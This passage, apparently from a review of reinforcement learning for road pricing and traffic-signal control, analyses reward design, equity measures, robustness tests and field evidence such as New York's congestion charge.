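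The regulator buys and sells all the credits. If it takes in over $200 more than it pays out in a day, it raises the price by five cents. If it pays out over $200 more than it takes in, it lowers the price by five cents. Over time, this brings the scheme's net revenue close to zero.

Equal free credits work much like the equal refund in the table above. A city could also give poorer travellers more credits, which Wu and colleagues present as the scheme's main advantage for equity. But they simulated only equal allocations and reported no results by income, so they didn't test this claim.

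The agent changes the charge once a day after observing the previous day's departures, the credit price and the current charge. Its reward is

r = −(average travel time / 24) − |p − 0.10|

where 24 minutes is the drive on an empty road and p is the share of travellers on public transport. The second term stands in for the limited capacity of public transport, which the simulator leaves out. Each percentage point away from 10% costs as much as 14 seconds of average travel time. Nothing in the reward depends on who pays.

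Wu and colleagues compared the agent with Bayesian optimisation, which tests a fixed charge, builds a statistical model of how results depend on the charge, and uses the model to choose the next charge to test. They ran 100 of these tests, each lasting 60 simulated days. The table shows averages over the last six days, and the last row gives the reward calculated from those averages.

| | No charge | Bayesian optimisation | Agent sets peak only | Agent sets whole curve |
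|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time (minutes) | 62.0 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 36.1 |
| Drivers' average (minutes) | 62.3 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Share on public transport | 11.0% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Reward | −2.59 | −1.47 | −1.61 | −1.54 |

Both agents performed far better than no charge and slightly worse than the best fixed charge. They moved more people onto public transport, which takes an hour plus waiting time. Wu and colleagues also gave the agent that set only the peak an advantage by fixing the timing and width of its curve at the values that Bayesian optimisation had found.

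The comparison favours Bayesian optimisation in one way, because it optimised the reward in the last six days while the agent optimised the total over all 60. The agent learned to raise the charge quickly at first and lower it as commuters adapted, which a fixed charge can't do. An agent should also have an advantage when conditions change. Wu and colleagues raised and lowered road capacity and demand by 10%, and an agent trained under the original conditions coped reasonably well. In two of the four cases, it did better than an agent trained for the new conditions, which they suspect reflects poor tuning. They did not test the fixed charge in these cases, so it might have coped just as well.

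### Keeping the charge steady

The agents' charges often swung up and down. When the charge is low, more people drive, the roads fill up, and the agent raises the charge. Drivers then switch to public transport, the roads clear, and the agent lowers the charge again. The credit price swings too, so commuters can't plan around either price.

Wu and colleagues borrowed a remedy from robotics that adds two penalties to the training objective:

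J = J₀ − λ₁ · D(π(s), π(s′)) − λ₂ · D(π(s), π(s + noise))

Here J₀ is the usual PPO objective, D measures how different two actions are, s is today's state and s′ is tomorrow's. The first penalty discourages different actions on consecutive days, and the second discourages them in nearly identical states.

The action is the change in the charge, so the first penalty is zero if the charge rises by the same amount every day and large if it goes up one day and down the next. This discourages swings but still allows a steady increase when traffic grows.

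Wu and colleagues tried each penalty with two ways of measuring the difference, using training settings that had produced large swings. Two of the four versions gave smoother charges and higher rewards. The peak charge settled at about 3.33 credits with one and about 4.11 with the other, a 23% increase. Wu and colleagues found it hard to explain why the versions behaved so differently. A technical choice can therefore change what commuters pay, so an authority should publish the charges each version produces before adopting one.

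### Ride-hailing fares against public incentives

A public authority often has to share the streets with companies that set their own prices. The 2026 study that defines the accessibility gap simulates this on the Sioux Falls network from 7 to 10 a.m. Travellers can drive, walk, cycle, share a commuter's car, hail a shared taxi or take a bus or metro, and can combine some of these. They fall into three income classes, which value an hour of their time at $5, $8 and $13.

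One agent sets fares for a company with 1,200 shared taxis, and its reward is the company's profit. Every 20 minutes it multiplies the base fare by a factor between 0.2 and 2 that depends on where the trip starts and ends. A second agent, for the authority, sets public transport discounts that also vary by place and time. Its reward is based on one of three goals: low total travel cost, low emissions or an even spread of gains, measured by the Gini index. The full public transport fare is $3.50 and the discount can reach $6, so the authority can pay people up to $2.50 to ride.

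When the company's agent acted alone, average traffic speed rose and fell repeatedly. According to the study, the agent cuts fares to attract riders, which leaves taxis in the wrong places. Requests then go unmet, the agent raises fares, and the cycle starts again. Speeds were steadier when the authority offered discounts, because public transport could absorb riders when fares rose.

The table compares the results with fixed taxi fares and no discounts. In every row, the company's agent sets its fares.

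| Authority's goal | Travel cost | Emissions | Company's profit | Gini index | Net public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounts | −3% | −11% | +14% | 0.67 | – |
| Travel cost | −17% | −8% | +1% | 0.63 | $6,103 |
| Emissions | −13% | −28% | 0% | 0.64 | $5,163 |
| Equity | −13% | −26% | +3% | 0.55 | $7,827 |

The study concludes that equity was the best overall goal. The equity agent came close to the emissions agent on emissions and matched it on travel cost. The agent that minimised travel cost did worst on emissions, worse even than offering no discounts. Its goal also has the bias described at the start of this section, because it converts time to money at each class's own rate. An hour lost by the richest class therefore counts 2.6 times as much as an hour lost by the poorest.

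The evidence that the equity agent was fairer depends on the measure. It had the lowest Gini index, which it was trained to minimise. But all three agents had Theil coefficients between 0.30 and 0.31, and the travel-cost agent did slightly better than the equity agent on the Atkinson index. The accessibility gap is stronger evidence, at −0.72 for the equity agent and about −0.3 for the others. The poorest class gained more than the richest under all three agents, and the difference was largest under the equity agent.

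The study reports that public transport "profit" rose by 74% under the equity goal, from $5,658 to $9,882, but that figure leaves out the discounts. The net public cost implies discounts of about $12,000, more than all the fares would have brought in at full price. After subtracting them, public transport lost about $2,200 instead of earning $5,658. Someone has to cover that loss, so whether the scheme is fair overall depends partly on who pays the taxes. The study suggests recovering some of the money from the company, for instance by taxing its extra profit.

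A simpler policy in the same study gave the poorest class half-price public transport and shared rides. This cut the share of trips involving private cars from 39% to 21%, but it also drew people off buses and trains, whose share fell from 49% to 38%. Emissions rose very slightly because the shared rides added to traffic. The discount was not tuned or limited to buses and trains. A well-chosen flat discount on public transport alone might come close to what the agents achieved, but the study did not test one.

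### Paid detours and toll quotas

Some places rule out tolls. *Learning to Incentivise* gives Finland as an example, and simulates payments to drivers in central Helsinki who agree to take a longer route. Each traveller has a small Q-learning program that decides which route to subsidise, if any. The payment slightly more than compensates for the extra minutes, so the driver always accepts.

With no limit on the budget, the scheme cut total travel time by 16% and paid out the equivalent of 11% of the original total. When the reward was for low emissions instead, carbon dioxide fell by 9% but travel time rose. Giving both goals equal weight improved both with an unlimited budget, but with a small budget travel time was slightly worse than with no payments. The paper is inconsistent about how minimising travel time affects emissions. According to the abstract, emissions increase, but in the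 results they are below the baseline at every budget.

The reward does not include equity, and payments raise a fairness problem of their own. The simulation measures payments in minutes, but a real authority would pay in money. A five-minute detour costs $3.33 for a driver who values time at $40 an hour, but only 83 cents for one who values it at $10. An authority trying to stretch its budget would therefore send the poorer driver on the detour. That driver accepts the payment and isn't worse off, but richer drivers get the fast roads without paying for them. The program also pays travellers one at a time until the budget runs out, so who gets paid depends partly on the order in which it processes them.

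A quota is another way to bring in equity. In *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma*, Mulomba Mukendi (2026) simulated a city of 100 zones where a program switches tolls on for 15 minutes at a time, up to 15,000 times. The program estimates from past data how much each toll would cut delays, then picks the tolls with the largest effects, without using reinforcement learning. Most of these tolls are in commercial zones, so Mulomba Mukendi required at least 25% of tolls to be in residential zones and at least 15% in mixed ones.

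The quota increased the number of residential tolls 34-fold and kept 93% of the total reduction in delay. The increase is so large mainly because residential zones had few tolls before, less than 1% of the total if the quota was only just met. An average residential toll costs eight cents to operate but saves about 0.6 minutes, which the study values at six cents.

The quota counts tolls as a service to the neighbourhood. Residents get shorter delays, but the study leaves out what drivers pay, and a poor area with more tolls could easily end up worse off. The program estimates emissions by multiplying each minute saved by a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so the estimate depends directly on the delays. All the data are synthetic, and the simulation assumes that a toll cuts delays by 10% in residential zones and 15% in commercial ones. It shows how a quota works, but a city would have to measure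 how its own drivers respond to tolls before using one.

### Reward, constraint or refund

Putting equity in the reward lets an agent search for prices that serve several goals at once, as in Sioux Falls. But the agent can improve an equity measure without making disadvantaged travellers better off. A gap in delays can close even as everyone's trips get slower, and a Gini index can fall while the poorest group loses money. Combining equity with travel time in one reward also requires an exchange rate between the two, such as vehicle-hours per point of the Gini index, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

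A constraint doesn't require choosing an exchange rate between travel time and equity. An agent could minimise total travel time subject to a limit on how much any income group may lose, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. In the table of three schemes, a rule that no group may lose would exclude scheme B despite its low Gini index. The rule's effect on travel time is also easy to measure by training the agent with and without it. None of these studies tried this.

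A limit on group averages would still miss inequality within each group. In the ride-hailing study, inequality within income classes accounted for 0.18 of the equity agent's Theil coefficient of 0.30, and differences between classes for 0.12. Two people with the same income can fare very differently if only one of them lives near a metro station. The limit would also need data on incomes and on trips that people gave up, which road sensors don't record.

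With a refund, the agent only has to manage traffic. In the two-road example, the refund reduced the Gini index from 0.50 to zero without changing traffic. A city can change the refund without retraining the agent, and anyone can check the formula. But a refund cannot give back time, so it does little for a low-paid worker who loses a job after arriving late. A city that controls its toll revenue would therefore do best to rely mainly on refunds and add limits on delay for the groups with the fewest alternatives. Including equity in the reward is the riskiest of the three options, because a flaw in the reward formula can make a bad result look like success.

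Refunds are much harder where a private company keeps the tolls, as on some express lanes. The public authority then has no toll revenue to share, so any protection for poorer drivers has to be in the contract. The forced discounts in the express-lane simulations suggest that the contract should specify who receives a discount as well as its size.

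## Traffic signals: rewards, hard limits and robustness tests

A city can also manage traffic by changing how long each road gets a green light. RL agents that control traffic signals have the same problems with rewards and limits as agents that set tolls, and a few signal agents have run on real streets.

### Green time instead of prices

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) used PPO to train an agent on a simulation of a junction in Kuwait, with traffic counts from sensors under the real road. The signals have four phases, each giving a green light to movements that can safely go together, such as east–west traffic driving straight on. At the start of each green, the agent observes how many cars are standing in each lane and how long they have waited, then chooses a green time of 15 to 60 seconds. Three seconds of yellow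 follow, and the phases always come in the same order, so a full cycle takes between 72 and 252 seconds.

A toll can lead drivers to travel at another hour, take the train or stay at home. A signal only divides green time among cars that have already set out, so giving more to one road leaves less for the others. But signal control doesn't require an assumption about what drivers will pay, and changing that assumption hurt the revenue agent's performance on LBJ the most. A signal's effects also appear within minutes, which makes credit assignment easier.

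Drivers may change their routes in response to signals. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) includes a toy model of a road with three junctions, where the agent is rewarded for keeping the longest queue short. If the agent repeats a certain switching pattern three times in a row, the road becomes so attractive that navigation apps send the city's traffic there and jam it. This rerouting is a rule written into the model, so it isn't evidence about real drivers, but a simulator with fixed routes couldn't show it.

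### Flow, queues and delay

Alsaqabi's reward combines three common measures:

r = 0.3 · N − 0.3 · Q − 0.03 · W

where N is the number of cars that crossed the junction since the last decision, Q is the number of standing cars and W is their total waiting time, both divided by the number of lanes. Alsaqabi then trained new agents with parts of the reward missing. The table shows average delay per car, across normal traffic and traffic 15% lighter and heavier.

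| Controller | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Agent, full reward | 27.8 seconds |
| Agent, no waiting-time penalty | 30.7 seconds |
| Agent, no queue penalty | 32.7 seconds |
| Agent, flow only | 76.6 seconds |
| Fixed timing | 49.1 seconds |

Rewarding flow alone has the same weakness as the arrivals reward in the Singapore studies. An agent that holds back traffic on the main road for two extra minutes still earns the reward for the waiting cars when it releases them. In the main experiment, every controller let through about the same number of cars in the day, roughly 36,225.

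Discounting may have made this worse. Alsaqabi's agent discounts future rewards by 0.5% per decision. It makes about 57 decisions an hour with 60-second greens and 200 with 15-second greens, so a car that crosses an hour from now counts as 0.75 of a car with long greens and 0.37 with short ones. This gives an agent rewarded only for flow an incentive to choose long greens even when the road is empty.

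*Large-scale traffic signal control using machine learning* (2019) also used flow as a reward. Training first moved towards the wrong policy, then corrected itself after about 2,000 iterations, except in heavy congestion. When the streets beyond a junction are full, few cars can cross whatever the signal does, so flow may give the agent little information about its choices.

Alsaqabi's study reports a 46.3% cut in queues and a 46.3% cut in delay, which are the same finding. Counting the standing cars every second and adding up the counts gives the total time that cars spend standing. With the agent, the average queue was 11.41 cars over 86,400 seconds, which makes about 985,800 seconds of standing time. Divided among 36,228 cars, that is 27.2 seconds each, the delay that the study reports for normal traffic.

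Delay can also include time lost by driving slowly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) measured delay as the actual travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. Cabrejas Egea and Howell (2020) point out in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* that such differences make it hard to rank rewards by comparing separate studies. The studies also differ in many other ways.

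### How pressure protects the next street

A queue reward counts only the cars waiting at the junction, so it ignores what happens to them afterwards. Pressure accounts for this by taking the number of cars waiting to cross and subtracting the number already on the street they would enter. MaxPressure, a rule that involves no learning, gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MPLight, an RL controller that uses pressure as both an observation and a reward.

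Suppose 20 cars are waiting on a main road and 12 on a side street. The street ahead of the main road's queue already holds 12 cars, and the one ahead of the side street's queue holds two. Each street ahead has room for 20 cars, and each green light lets up to seven cross. No new cars arrive, and none leave the streets ahead. The main road has the longer queue, but its pressure is 20 − 12 = 8, while the side street's is 12 − 2 = 10.

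| | Longest queue first | Highest pressure first |
|---|---|---|
| First green | Main road, 7 cars cross | Side street, 7 cars cross |
| Second green | Main road, 1 car crosses | Main road, 7 cars cross |
| Cars that cross in total | 8 | 14 |
| Cars on the next main-road street | 20, full | 19 |

After the first green in the left-hand column, 13 cars are still waiting on the main road and 12 on the side street, so the main road gets green again. Only one car fits into the next street, and any driver who follows gets stuck in the middle of the junction.

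Pressure in this simple form can be high even when the next street is full. If 35 cars are waiting on the main road and the street ahead is full with 20, the pressure is 35 − 20 = 15, and the main road gets a green light although no car can move. Measuring each queue as a share of its road's capacity avoids this. If the main road can hold 40 cars before the junction, its pressure becomes 35/40 − 20/20 = −0.125.

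A queue reward can still work well across several junctions. Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, compared MaxPressure with agents rewarded for short queues on a simulated corridor of three junctions. The agents kept queues stable over a substantially wider range of demand than MaxPressure did, even though they had trained on only one mix of traffic.

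Song and colleagues then placed copies of one agent at 13 junctions in a row, each observing only its own junction. With 700 metres between junctions, about 57% of main-road cars drove through all 13 without stopping. A single junction let 93% through without a stop, so if the timings had been unrelated, only about 39% would have passed all 13 without stopping. The groups of cars that one junction released helped to set the timing at the next, even though the agents had not learned to coordinate.

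### Erratic switching

Traffic counts fluctuate from second to second, and an agent that reacts to every fluctuation may keep changing the lights. Each change wastes time while the junction clears. If clearing takes five seconds, a signal that changes after ten seconds of green loses a third of its time, while one that changes after 55 seconds loses a twelfth.

*Perimeter Control with Heterogeneous Metering Rates for Cordon Signals* (2023) discourages this with a penalty. At each step, the agent gains a point if the total time cars spend standing has fallen since the previous step, and loses a point if it hasn't. It also loses a point for every approach that is too full, and a point if there were too many yellow phases in its last ten actions.

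The penalty on yellow phases is sensible, but the main reward is flawed because it ignores the size of each change. Suppose the total standing time stays at 100 minutes. The agent loses a point at each step and has −5 after five steps. If it instead lets the total jump to 140 and then cuts it by ten minutes a step until it is back at 100, it loses one point and gains four, ending at +3. It could therefore score higher by holding cars back and releasing them gradually, much as a toll agent can profit by jamming the free lanes first. The penalty for full approaches limits how far it could take this. Rewarding the size of the reduction would remove the incentive, because the jump of 40 minutes would cancel the four reductions of ten.

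### The trouble with an emissions reward

Rewarding a traffic-signal agent directly for lower emissions may not be the best way to cut them. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) tested this reward on a simulated crossing of two roads. The agent improved during its first simulated hour and then stopped improving. It ended up causing more carbon dioxide than an agent rewarded for higher average speed.

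Rewarding gentle braking alone did not reduce emissions. Emissions tended to be higher in the runs where this reward was higher, perhaps because a car standing at a red light doesn't brake but its engine keeps running. A reward that gave equal weight to short queues and gentle braking led to the lowest emissions, although neither measure worked well alone. A reward that combined queue length with speed worked only when the weight on queues was close to zero.

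In Pan and colleagues' terms, the braking reward is an ontological error because it measures the wrong thing. The emissions reward measures exactly what it should, so the agent must have failed to learn from it. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that many factors outside the agent's control affect emissions, which would make it hard for the agent to tell which signal changes helped.

Longer training might have changed the result. The agents trained for 21,800 five-second steps, or about 30 simulated hours, while the simpler of two agents trained by Kwesiga and colleagues needed almost 500 hours. The learning method, a neural-network version of Q-learning, also calculates its targets from a saved copy of the network. The program updated that copy every 10,000 steps, so it did so only twice during training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against emissions rewards in general.

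A city may not need an emissions term in the reward to reduce emissions. Alsaqabi's agent had none, but cars produced 23% less carbon dioxide than with fixed timing because they spent less time idling.

### Rules an agent must not be able to break

Conflicting movements must never have a green light at the same time. Each green has to last a minimum time, and cars already in the junction need time to clear it before cross traffic starts. A penalty is too weak to enforce these rules, so designers remove unsafe actions from the agent's choices.

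Kwesiga and colleagues copied the layout of real signal controllers, which divide the traffic at a junction into eight phases and run two at a time. Of the 28 possible pairs, the agent can choose only the eight that are compatible, and both phases on one road must end before any phase on the crossing road begins. At each decision, the program also rules out pairs that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance period. If the policy gives three pairs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first isn't allowed, the other two are rescaled to 60% and 40%.

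*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) also lets its agents choose among eight safe phases. Five seconds of yellow and red follow every phase change, except for movements that are green in both phases, which stay green. These rules limit what the agents can do, just as clipping a toll keeps it within a price range. An engineer can check the list of allowed actions without understanding the neural network that chooses from it.

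Built-in rules can also limit waiting. Alsaqabi's design fixes the order of phases and caps each green at 60 seconds, so every movement gets a green within 192 seconds of losing it. An agent that can choose phases in any order does not guarantee a maximum wait unless its designers add a limit.

### A limit on side-street waiting

Without such a limit, an agent that minimises total delay may neglect quiet roads. When Kwesiga and colleagues tested an agent on an unfamiliar traffic pattern, it reduced delay on most of the busier movements but slightly increased it for left turns from the cross street. Only 60 cars an hour made that turn in each direction, and the researchers suggest that the agent gives such small flows less priority because they add little to total delay.

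A city can trade off a limit on side-street waiting against other goals, unlike the rules against collisions. Suppose 60 cars an hour arrive evenly on a side street, and each green light they get delays main-road traffic by a total of 200 seconds. The table shows the hourly delay for three ways of timing the signal.

| Side street gets green every | Main-road delay | Side-street delay | Total delay | Side-street cars that wait over 90 seconds |
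|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 seconds | 80 minutes | 75 minutes | 155 minutes | 24 |
| 120 seconds | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 160 minutes | 15 |
| 90 seconds | 133 minutes | 45 minutes | 178 minutes | 0 |

An agent rewarded for low total delay would choose 150 seconds. Constrained optimisation could instead minimise total delay while allowing no more than 15 waits an hour to exceed 90 seconds. The multiplier would rise until the penalty for each long wait equalled between about 0.6 and 1.2 minutes of delay, and the agent would then choose 120 seconds. Total delay would increase by only 3%, and nine fewer drivers an hour would have a long wait.

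This constraint applies to each vehicle separately. A limit on the side street's average wait would be weaker, because many short waits could offset a few very long ones. The agent also needs to observe how long cars have waited. Kwesiga and colleagues' agent observes only how many vehicles are in each lane, so it can't distinguish a driver who has just arrived from one who has waited three minutes. If a city wants an absolute limit, it can add a rule outside the policy that gives the side street a green light before any driver's wait reaches that limit.

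### Sharing delay between ramps

Ramp meters are signals that control how many cars join a motorway. They keep the motorway moving by making drivers wait on the ramps, and some drivers can wait much longer than others. An agent rewarded for average speed would have the same incentive as the merging car that stopped on the ramp.

Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, shared the delay more evenly by extending ALINEA, a widely used feedback rule that involves no learning. Their formula is

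new q = q + K · (ô − o) + K_c · (q̄ − q)

where q is the rate at which a ramp lets cars in, o is the share of time that cars cover the motorway detectors, and ô is the target for that share. These terms make up the original rule, which lets in fewer cars when the motorway is too full. The last term is new. It compares the ramp with q̄, the average rate at neighbouring ramps, giving more weight to closer ones. If K_c is 0.2 and a ramp lets in 300 cars an hour while its neighbours average 500, the new term adds 40.

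The table shows results from a simulation of Amsterdam's A10 ring road, using the best version of the new rule.

| | No metering | ALINEA | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay at the worst ramp | 550 seconds | 330 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Gini index of delay across ramps | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Total delay | 3,591 hours | 2,230 hours | 1,479 hours |
| Vehicles that set off | 44,994 | 44,812 | 40,798 |

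Delay became shorter and more even, but about 4,000 fewer vehicles set off than with ALINEA. If those vehicles were waiting to enter the simulated network and the total leaves out their delay, an average wait of 11 minutes would cancel the improvement over ALINEA. Riehl and colleagues also assume that the ramps have enough room for the queues. On a short ramp, the queue would spill back onto city streets and delay drivers who never use the motorway.

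### Why actuated control is the fairer comparison

Alsaqabi's main result is that the agent reduced delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timing, which gives a road the same green time whether or not anyone is waiting. Actuated control, which Kwesiga and colleagues describe as the prevailing practice, uses detectors to lengthen or end a green according to traffic. Comparing an agent with actuated control therefore shows what learning adds to reacting to traffic. Alsaqabi's agent had 34.4% less delay than an actuated rule, so the actuated rule achieved about two fifths of the agent's saving over fixed timing without any learning.

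The rule in that comparison is unusual, though, because it fixes the length of each green when the green starts. The length is 15 seconds plus 0.9 seconds for every standing car, up to 60 seconds. With 20 cars waiting, the green lasts 33 seconds even if the road is empty after 20 seconds. Ordinary actuated control could end that green early. Alsaqabi tuned the rule carefully, but a better rule might have narrowed the gap.

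Other simulations found smaller gains over actuated control. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) modelled a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, and reduced delay by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents with the actuated plans in use on a real corridor of seven junctions. Travel time was 24% shorter in one direction but about the same in the direction of the afternoon peak, because engineers had already tuned the existing plans to favour that direction.

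### Unfamiliar demand

A controller has to work on days that differ from its training data. Alsaqabi tested the agent on lighter and heavier traffic, and also trained it on weekdays and tested it on a Kuwaiti weekend, when traffic peaks at different times. The table shows average delay in seconds.

| Traffic | Fixed timing | Actuated rule | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
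| 15% lighter | 43.3 | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| 15% heavier | 52.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
| Friday | 44.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 |
| Saturday | 48.6 | 40.2 | 26.6 |

The agent kept most of its advantage throughout. But these are moderate changes at a single junction, with no neighbouring junction to block.

Kwesiga and colleagues tested larger changes in which roads drivers came from and where they went. They trained one agent on a single traffic pattern and another on three. When tested on a pattern from their training, both agents produced 11% to 32% less delay than actuated control, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, the agent trained on one pattern did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The agent trained on three did better than actuated control on most movements, even though the researchers had optimised the actuated timings for that pattern.

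The second agent's test was easier in one respect, because the new pattern was more like one it had trained on. On the study's measure of dissimilarity, the new pattern scored 0.60 against the first agent's only training pattern, but 0.35 against the closest of the second agent's three. Varied training helps partly because it makes a new pattern less likely to differ greatly from all the training patterns. Kwesiga and colleagues also used only traffic from about half the junction's capacity to slightly above capacity. Outside that range, minimum or maximum green times largely determine the signal timing, so the choice of controller matters less.

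Moving an agent to a different road network is harder still. Zou and colleagues trained several RL controllers on one simulated grid and tested them without further training on networks from Jinan and Hangzhou. On one Jinan dataset, average travel time was 453 seconds with fixed timing, 274 with MaxPressure and 472 with CoLight, an RL controller trained only on the grid. When CoLight was trained on the Jinan dataset, its average was 272.

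However, the size of the drop in performance is uncertain because the tables may contain errors. CoLight's results with and without this training differ by exactly 200.00, 200.00, 250.00, 200.00 and 100.00 seconds on the five datasets. For another controller, the difference is exactly 400.00 seconds on four of them. Separate simulations would almost never produce such round differences.

Pei and colleagues tried to prepare signal agents for difficult traffic through distributionally robust training. They first trained nine agents on a grid of nine junctions with evenly spread traffic. They then trained another neural network to mix eight demand patterns in the proportions that made drivers wait longest. Finally, they trained the agents further on these mixtures.

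The retrained agents did better on all eight patterns. The average queue on the worst pattern fell from 105 to 51 vehicles, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second. On a ninth pattern, based on Sioux Falls and new to both sets of agents, queues fell by 42%.

It isn't clear how much of this came from concentrating on the worst cases. The retrained agents had also trained for longer and on more varied traffic, in 160-minute episodes. The original agents had seen only one demand pattern, in 15-minute episodes, although the tests lasted an hour. Training a third set of agents for as long as the retrained ones, on an even mix of the eight patterns, would have helped isolate the effect of concentrating on the worst cases. Pei and colleagues also didn't compare their agents with fixed or actuated signals. The second network chose traffic that was difficult for the original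 agents and did not adapt as the agents improved during retraining, so the retrained agents could have new weaknesses that it never tested.

### Signals on real streets

An early live test took place in Lemgo, Germany. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) describes it as the first in the world to use RL to control the signals at a real junction. The researchers trained the agent in a simulation of the junction with measured rush-hour traffic (Fraunhofer, *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*). News coverage reported an improvement of 10 to 15%, but this figure came from computer simulations, according to carsales' *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (2022).

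VivaCity, the company where Cabrejas Egea and Howell did their research on rewards, has tested machine-learning signals in Britain. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme, reports that journey times at a junction in Salford fell by 23% in 2021. VivaCity reports the same percentage for one junction, where the average journey fell from 55 to 43 seconds. Its figures are based on 103,525 journeys with the old system and 57,660 with the new one.

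The system did less well in Cambridge, where it was compared with a stronger competitor, a recently recalibrated version of the established adaptive system MOVA. It only matched MOVA's journey times, although it was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Connecting Cambridgeshire doesn't say whether the algorithm uses reinforcement learning.

Signal controllers can improve live traffic without RL. At a busy junction in San Anselmo, California, a controller runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and picks the best timing from a list of allowed plans. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that the controller cut the time drivers spend at the junction by about 30%.

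Zou and colleagues report the most detailed live test of an RL-trained controller. They trained a small language model on 3,000 traffic situations with decisions approved by human experts, then on a simulated grid with a reward for short queues and waits. The model now helps to control ten junctions in a large, unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between the model and its usual manual control, and the researchers measured queues in the weekday evening rush hour.

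| | Manual control | Language model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4% |
| Staff time per day | Over 2 hours | Over half an hour | About 75% |

Alternating by week is a good design because both methods are tested in similar traffic. But each method ran for only three weeks, and the researchers don't report how much queues varied from day to day, so a difference of three vehicles could be partly due to chance.

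The model also had less freedom than the agents in the simulations. For routine traffic, it draws up a timing plan from a forecast of the next day's traffic, and human experts approve it before it takes effect. It makes immediate changes only during incidents, under supervision. The test therefore measured how well the model and its supervisors plan together, and provides little evidence of how an agent would perform if it controlled the signals alone. Zou and colleagues also couldn't collect data on how drivers responded, so they don't know whether the shorter queues attracted traffic from other roads.

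## Field evidence on spillovers and driver response

Field studies have measured how drivers respond to road prices and whether traffic moves to other roads. Legislatures, road agencies or the researchers themselves set all the prices in these studies, and none came from a reinforcement-learning agent. The results can therefore test the assumptions in the simulators, but not a trained policy.

### New York's $9 charge

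Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. The charge is 75% lower at other hours. Cook and colleagues measured its effects using Google Maps speed data from across the metropolitan area.

In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, an early version of their work, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) reported that average weekday speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 mph, or 18%. But traffic in most cities was faster in January and February than in the months before, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the charge's effect. They therefore used speeds in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have been without the charge. Compared with that estimate, the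 increase was 15%.

In the August 2026 version, the average increase in speed is 11%, with 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. Cook and colleagues think some drivers returned once they learned that driving was faster. When a city widens a road, returning drivers can cancel the whole gain in speed. In New York they still have to pay the charge, and speeds settled above their old level. The charge had little or no effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of pedestrians.

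The table compares the speed increases in the two versions. It groups the roads outside the zone by the share of their drivers who also drove in the zone before the charge began.

| | March 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Roads inside the zone | 15% | 11% |
| Roads outside, share of 80–100% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Roads outside, share of 0–20% | 4% | 1–1.5% on highways and main roads |
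| Trips into the zone | 8% | 3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | 8% | 4% |
| Trips out of the zone | 3% | 6.2% |
| Trips entirely outside | 1% | 0.4–1.9% |

The early version covered only the first two months. Its estimates for the roads and trips leading into the zone were more than double the later ones, while its estimate for trips out of the zone was half the later figure. Changes in the analysis may explain part of the difference. Even so, a city that judged a toll agent after two months could be badly wrong about its effects on roads without a toll.

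### Why spillovers can go either way

The same charge can speed up one road and slow down another. For example, if a charge removes 10% of trips into a zone, a road where half the drivers are heading for the zone loses 5% of its traffic. A road where only a fifth are heading there loses 2%, and if drivers avoiding the zone add 3%, its traffic rises by 1% overall.

Cook and colleagues cite research finding that London's congestion charge reduced traffic on unpriced roads leading into the centre, while Milan's increased it on those that drivers could use to go round the zone. Before New York's charge began, 90% of the economists in one survey expected it to reduce congestion substantially in the zone, but most were uncertain about its effect on roads just outside.

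On most roads in New York, traffic fell more from lost trips than it rose from diversion. The gain in speed also depended on how crowded each road already was. Removing a tenth of the cars barely changes speeds on a road that is nearly empty or far beyond its capacity, but between those extremes, removing even a few can make a large difference. Traffic density changed by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but the change in speed was over 5 mph larger on the bridge. A simulator that places a road at the wrong point on the curve relating density to speed will give the agent the wrong reward for a toll, even if it predicts the number of cars correctly.

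### Small gains on millions of trips

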